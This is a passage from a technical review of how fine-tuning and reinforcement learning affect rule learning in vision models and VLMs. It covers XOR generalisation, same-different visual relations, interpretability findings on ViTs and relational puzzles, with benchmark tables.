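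This result differs from the large RL gain in unfamiliar cities. This may be because the navigation reward penalised missed landmarks, so RL trained recognition directly, while the robot received rewards only for grasping and placing objects.

### RL is gradient training too

The failures on XOR and the logic puzzles suggest that gradient training often learns something other than the rule when the examples cover a narrow range and only the final answer counts. This is easier to defend than the broader claim that gradient training cannot teach a rule. The RL results count against the broader claim, because PPO and GRPO, the other RL algorithm in these studies, also adjust the weights by following gradients, as does SFT on chains of thought.

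Replacing SFT with RL would not by itself change this for XOR. Suppose the model writes only its answer, and let p be the probability it gives to the correct one. SFT follows the gradient of log p. RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one follows, on average,

p × ∇log p = ∇p,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Since ∇log p is ∇p divided by p, the two gradients point in the same direction for any one picture. They differ only in size, which changes how much each picture counts in the total. Both methods are satisfied once the model gives the right answers for all eight three-digit strings, and neither learns anything about strings of five.

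SFT and RL differ more when many outputs are correct. A hand of cards can have several solutions, and a model can reach the same answer through different written steps. SFT pushes the model towards the output in the example, whereas RL can reinforce any correct output the model already tends to produce. A fairer test of RL on XOR would therefore let the model write out steps, train it on three-digit pictures and test it on five-digit ones.

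RL would also quickly run out of training signal on those pictures. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and rewards each one relative to the group's average, so a group in which every answer is right gives no training signal. At the 99.83% accuracy that SFT reached on three digits, every answer would be right in at least 98% of groups of eight.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VICO*, address this problem by training a second model to edit the images during training. It aims for edits that leave the first model answering about half the questions correctly, where the variance of the reward, p(1 − p) for accuracy p, is highest. For rendered scenes, the second model edits a list of the objects and their properties. A program then draws the new picture and runs the original question on the edited list to recompute the answer. The training data therefore include covariate shifts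 with correct labels, while the question's logic stays fixed.

After this training on rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.4% over nine visual benchmarks, compared with 63.2% before training and 65.4% after direct training with GRPO. These benchmarks cover mathematics, charts and general questions about images, so the gain does not show whether the model applies one fixed rule more reliably. But the editing method could add objects to the pictures as training proceeds. In the XOR task, this would provide longer rows, which neither SFT nor RL can produce from three-digit pictures. A fair test would then need even longer rows than those used in training.

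## Same or different: a rule that fine-tuning can carry to new images

Fine-tuning on final answers alone can teach a rule that works far outside the training images. The clearest case is the same-different task, in which a network classifies two objects in an image as identical or different. The rule applies to any objects, so researchers can train a network on one kind of object and test it on another.

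For years this task was a standard example of what neural networks could not learn properly. Much of the early work used convolutional networks (CNNs), which combine small neighbouring areas of an image into larger ones. Kim, Ricci and Serre found in 2018 that CNNs without pretraining tended to memorise the training images. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes later findings that CNNs can learn to sort abstract shapes into same and different. But Puebla and Bowers showed in 2022 that pretrained CNNs that had learned the task on one kind of image failed on others. The debate about CNNs continues with *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025).

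### Four kinds of object

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, built four sets of images, each with a different kind of object: squiggles (random closed curves), handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of everyday things. Each image showed two objects at random positions on a white background, and "same" meant identical pixel for pixel. Each set had 6,400 training images, half of them "same", and the test objects never appeared in training.

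The researchers compared ResNet-50, a CNN, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts the image into patches and can compare any two of them from its first layer, while a CNN can compare distant parts only in its later layers. The researchers started each network from random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet (photographs with category labels), or weights from CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. They added a simple classifier and trained all the weights to answer "same" or "different".

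They trained each version five times with different random seeds. The next table gives the median percentage of correct answers after training on squiggles.

| Network | Pretraining | New squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.8 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
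| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 95.4 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |

The two pretrained ViTs do almost equally well on new squiggles, but only the one with CLIP pretraining also applies the rule to other objects. A test on squiggles alone would have shown little difference between them. Both models have the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same images, so most of the difference must come from their pretraining.

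It is less clear why CLIP pretraining helps so much. CLIP used 400 million images, compared with at most 14 million for ImageNet, and the images were more varied. The captions may also have helped, since some contain phrases such as "two of". More fine-tuning data can apparently make up for some of the difference in pretraining. Tartaglini and colleagues report that the ViT with ImageNet pretraining needed at least 25,600 fine-tuning images, made from at least 1,024 different squiggles, to do well out of distribution.

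The best result also depends somewhat on chance. One of the five CLIP ViTs trained on squiggles did substantially worse on all three other kinds of object. The runs differed only in the order of the training images, so that order can determine whether a network learns a rule that transfers. Each of the three failures on digits and shapes came from a single run.

### Training images without easy cues

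The choice of training images mattered as much as the pretraining. Every row in this table is for a CLIP ViT, and the figures are again median percentages of correct answers.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

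A network trained on photographs, the most realistic images, does no better than guessing on squiggles, probably because it relies on colour and texture, which squiggles lack. In the set of coloured shapes, two different objects differ in colour, texture and shape at once, so a network that compares only their colours gets every training image right.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested which properties the networks used by making pairs that matched in some ways and differed in others. A ViT without pretraining, trained on coloured shapes, called 86% of pairs "same" when only their colour matched. A ViT with CLIP pretraining did so for 12% of those pairs, but for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture and differed only in shape. That share fell to 2% when the researchers painted all the training shapes a uniform grey.

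However, removing a cue has a drawback. The network trained on grey shapes also labelled as "same" 47% of pairs that differed only in texture, a property it had never needed to use.

Images without colour can also allow a shortcut. The researchers trained a CLIP ViT on squares of random noise, which can be told apart by comparing a few pixels. It scored about 97% on shapes and photographs but 50.3% on squiggles, probably because small areas of a squiggle image are mostly blank. Good training images for this rule seem to be those that require the model to compare whole objects.

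Some of the low scores in the table understate how well a network separates "same" from "different". The character-trained network gets only 55.3% of squiggle images right, but its AUC on them is 0.93. AUC is the probability that a random "same" image gets a higher score for "same" than a random "different" one. The network therefore ranks the images well but puts the boundary between the two answers in the wrong place. The networks trained on shapes and photographs have AUCs of only 0.62 and 0.63 on squiggles, so moving the boundary would not fix their low accuracy.

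### Close enough to count as the same

Tartaglini and colleagues tested the best network on 1,024 realistic renderings of pairs of 3D objects on a table. Each object was turned at random, so two views of the same mug differ in almost every pixel. CLIP ViTs still scored between 80% and 90% without further training, which rules out a test for exact, pixel-by-pixel identity.

The researchers think the network turns each object into a vector and answers "same" when the two vectors are similar enough. This would explain its mistakes on test sets that Puebla and Bowers designed. It did very well on most of them, but on four harder sets, such as pairs of rectangles with slightly different proportions, it answered "same" almost every time. The different objects in these sets had more similar vectors than different squiggles do, so they passed a similarity threshold that worked for squiggles.

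Mirror images caused similar mistakes. When each "different" pair showed an object and its reflection, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs. Pretraining may be the cause, because developers often flip training images horizontally and keep the label.

Whether this counts as failing to learn the rule depends on how "same" is defined, and the network had no prompt that defined it. Two different random squiggles are almost never mirror images of each other, so "identical" and "identical or mirrored" fit the training answers equally well. Pretraining seems to have determined which one the network learned. The XOR prompt, by contrast, specified exactly what to compute.

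### Looking inside the network

Accuracy alone can't show how a network reaches its answers, even when it stays high on new images. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined the internal steps of ViTs that had learned the task. Each object in the images had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, making 256 kinds. A network could in principle memorise the 256 matching pairs and answer "different" to everything else, without comparing the two objects.

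They first measured which patches each patch attends to. In a 12-layer CLIP ViT, patches in the early layers attend mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention to the other object peaks at layer 6, about where the network switches from processing the objects separately to relating them.

Attention patterns only suggest what a network computes, so the researchers also changed its internal values. They found one part of an object's representation that held its colour and another that held its shape. For example, the correct answer for an image of a red square and a blue square is "different". If the researchers replace the internal value for blue with the value for red, a network that compares objects should answer "same". In the early layers, the replacement usually had this effect, and changing the colour left the shape intact.

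They then replaced the colours of both objects with the same new value, one that matched no real colour. When this value was the sum of two known colours' values, the network usually changed its answer to "same", even though a stored list of matching pairs would have no entry for such a colour. Values halfway between two known colours worked less well, and random values did not work at all. The comparison therefore generalises within the range of values the network normally produces, but fails outside it.

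A harder task gave more direct evidence that the network represents the relation itself. Each image contained two pairs of objects, and the network had to say whether both pairs showed the same relation. If one pair matched and the other did not, the answer was "different". With d₁ and d₂ equal to 1 for a pair that differs and 0 for one that matches, the answer is "different" exactly when

d₁ ⊕ d₂ = 1.

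This makes the task an XOR of two same-different judgements. ViTs pretrained with CLIP or with DINOv2, which uses images without captions, scored at least 97% on new images of the same kind as those in training. Pretraining with captions is therefore not essential for learning the task, at least on images of that kind.

Lepori and colleagues found one direction in the CLIP network's internal values that stood for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 made the network treat the pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. In later layers, a simple classifier could still read the judgement, but changing it there no longer changed the answer. A network does not always use the information that researchers can read from it at a given layer, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the readings.

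The researchers also tested whether these stages help a network learn the rule. They trained ViTs without pretraining on a limited set of colour and shape combinations and added one or two extra training signals. One signal rewarded the network for keeping shape and colour in separate parts of its representation, and the other for attending within objects first and between them later. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new images with familiar and unfamiliar combinations.

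| Extra signal | Two objects, familiar | Two objects, unfamiliar | Two pairs, familiar | Two pairs, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 86.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Order of attention | 93.9 | 92.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | not reported | not reported | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either signal is enough for a single comparison, but the XOR of two comparisons needs both. The first signal also requires labels for each object's shape and colour. These labels are much like the concept labels that improved digit reading, except that here the network still learns the rule itself.

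Pretraining seems to provide these stages without the extra signals, but not always. A ViT pretrained with DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2, did not show the same sequence on the task with two pairs. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the method, but they did not test this.

### From image encoders to full VLMs

All of these networks are image encoders with a classifier on top. In a VLM, the encoder's output passes to a language model, which may not use all the relevant information in it.

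Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, measured this loss on puzzles in which a VLM sees six images that follow a hidden rule and six that don't, and must classify a thirteenth. For comparison, they used a method that needs no language model. They averaged the encoder's vectors for each group and assigned the new image to the group with the more similar average. Most of the VLMs they tested did no better than this method.

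The next table shows the results for Phi-3.5-vision, a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters. The hidden rule in OpenWorld is a visual concept, while in HOI it is a relation between a person and an object, such as someone jumping on a motorcycle.

| Method | OpenWorld | HOI |
|---|---|---|
| VLM before tuning | 59.0 | 52.1 |
| Comparison with group averages | 84.0 | 71.9 |
| Learned vectors after the prompt | 94.2 | 63.2 |
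| LoRA | 92.2 | 78.6 |

The third method, postfix tuning, leaves the model's weights and its representation of the images unchanged. It was enough for concepts but helped much less with relations. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, did far better on relations. The researchers found the same pattern in their other models and conclude that relational reasoning requires changes to the model itself. That seems plausible, but HOI also had eight times as many training examples, and the simple method scored lower on it, so the two sets differ in other ways besides whether the rule is relational.

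Adapting the encoder as well as the language model brought no further gain on OpenWorld. The encoder's features were already good enough, and the language model had to learn to use them.

The tuned models kept high accuracy on HOI test images with unseen objects and actions, but changing the prompt could still lower it. On OpenWorld, Vompa and colleagues moved all the images to the end of the prompt. A version of Phi with only the connection between encoder and language model tuned fell from 90.2% to 73.8%. The untuned model did better with the same format, scoring 79.4%. With LoRA tuning, accuracy fell by only about two points.

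Robustness also depended on the training objective. The researchers added a term to the loss that pulls the new image's representation towards the average of its group. On HOI, all three models trained this way lost accuracy when the prompt format changed, while only one of the three trained with the ordinary loss did. A model can therefore apply a relation to new images and still depend on the wording or order of the prompt.

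Solving these puzzles requires finding a hidden rule rather than making a fixed judgement about two objects. Research on binding, the ability to keep track of which features belong to which object, provides more direct evidence that VLMs have mechanisms for comparing objects. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes VLMs that use an object's position as an index. Some attention heads work out the object's position, and others use that position to retrieve the object's features. Because the index does not depend on what the object looks like, it works somewhat like a variable in a program.

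The encoder supplies most of this information about position, and the language model is a second, weaker source, according to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Strengthening these signals corrected binding errors on natural images. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), training on images made language models rely more on such symbol-like binding, but the exact method varied with the encoder and even with the random starting weights.

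VLMs can be very accurate at binding, or telling which features go together, without written reasoning. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) reports that four recent VLMs scored 98.0% to 99.9% on binding questions, where guessing gives 25%, and 72.4% to 86.5% on questions about number, where guessing gives 50%. If these abilities carry over to fine-tuning, a VLM should learn a rule about two given objects more easily than one that depends on how many objects there are.

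### Why two objects are easier than five digits

The XOR of two digits is 1 exactly when the digits differ, so an XOR task with rows of two digits would be a same-different task. The difficulty in the digit experiments came from longer rows, and the same-different experiments never added objects between training and test.

Memorised answers are also less useful for the squiggles than for the binary strings. There are only eight strings of three binary digits, but the 1,200 training squiggles form 719,400 different pairs, and the training images show at most 3,200 of them. The test squiggles are all new, so memorised pairs don't help. This variety alone was not enough to teach the rule, because the networks without pretraining memorised the squiggle images and stayed near 50% on new ones.

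The CLIP networks also had features that already encoded part of the relation. When Tartaglini and colleagues froze a CLIP ViT and trained only the classifier, it scored between 81.9% and 100% on new objects of the kind used in training, but mostly close to 50% on other kinds. So pretraining had not supplied the complete rule, and fine-tuning had to adapt the features before the comparison would work on any object. The pretrained VLM had no comparable head start on five-digit XOR.

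These features may also explain how a network can succeed on photographs after training only on squiggles. The two kinds of image have almost nothing in common at the pixel level, but if the network reduces each pair to how similar its objects are, many pairs of photographs fall within the range of similarity covered in training. The rectangles fell outside that range, and the network failed on them.

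XOR can be reduced in a similar way. A network can update a running result digit by digit, comparing only the result so far with the next digit at each step. But training on images with two objects doesn't require a network to repeat the comparison, and neither does training on three digits with only the final answer.
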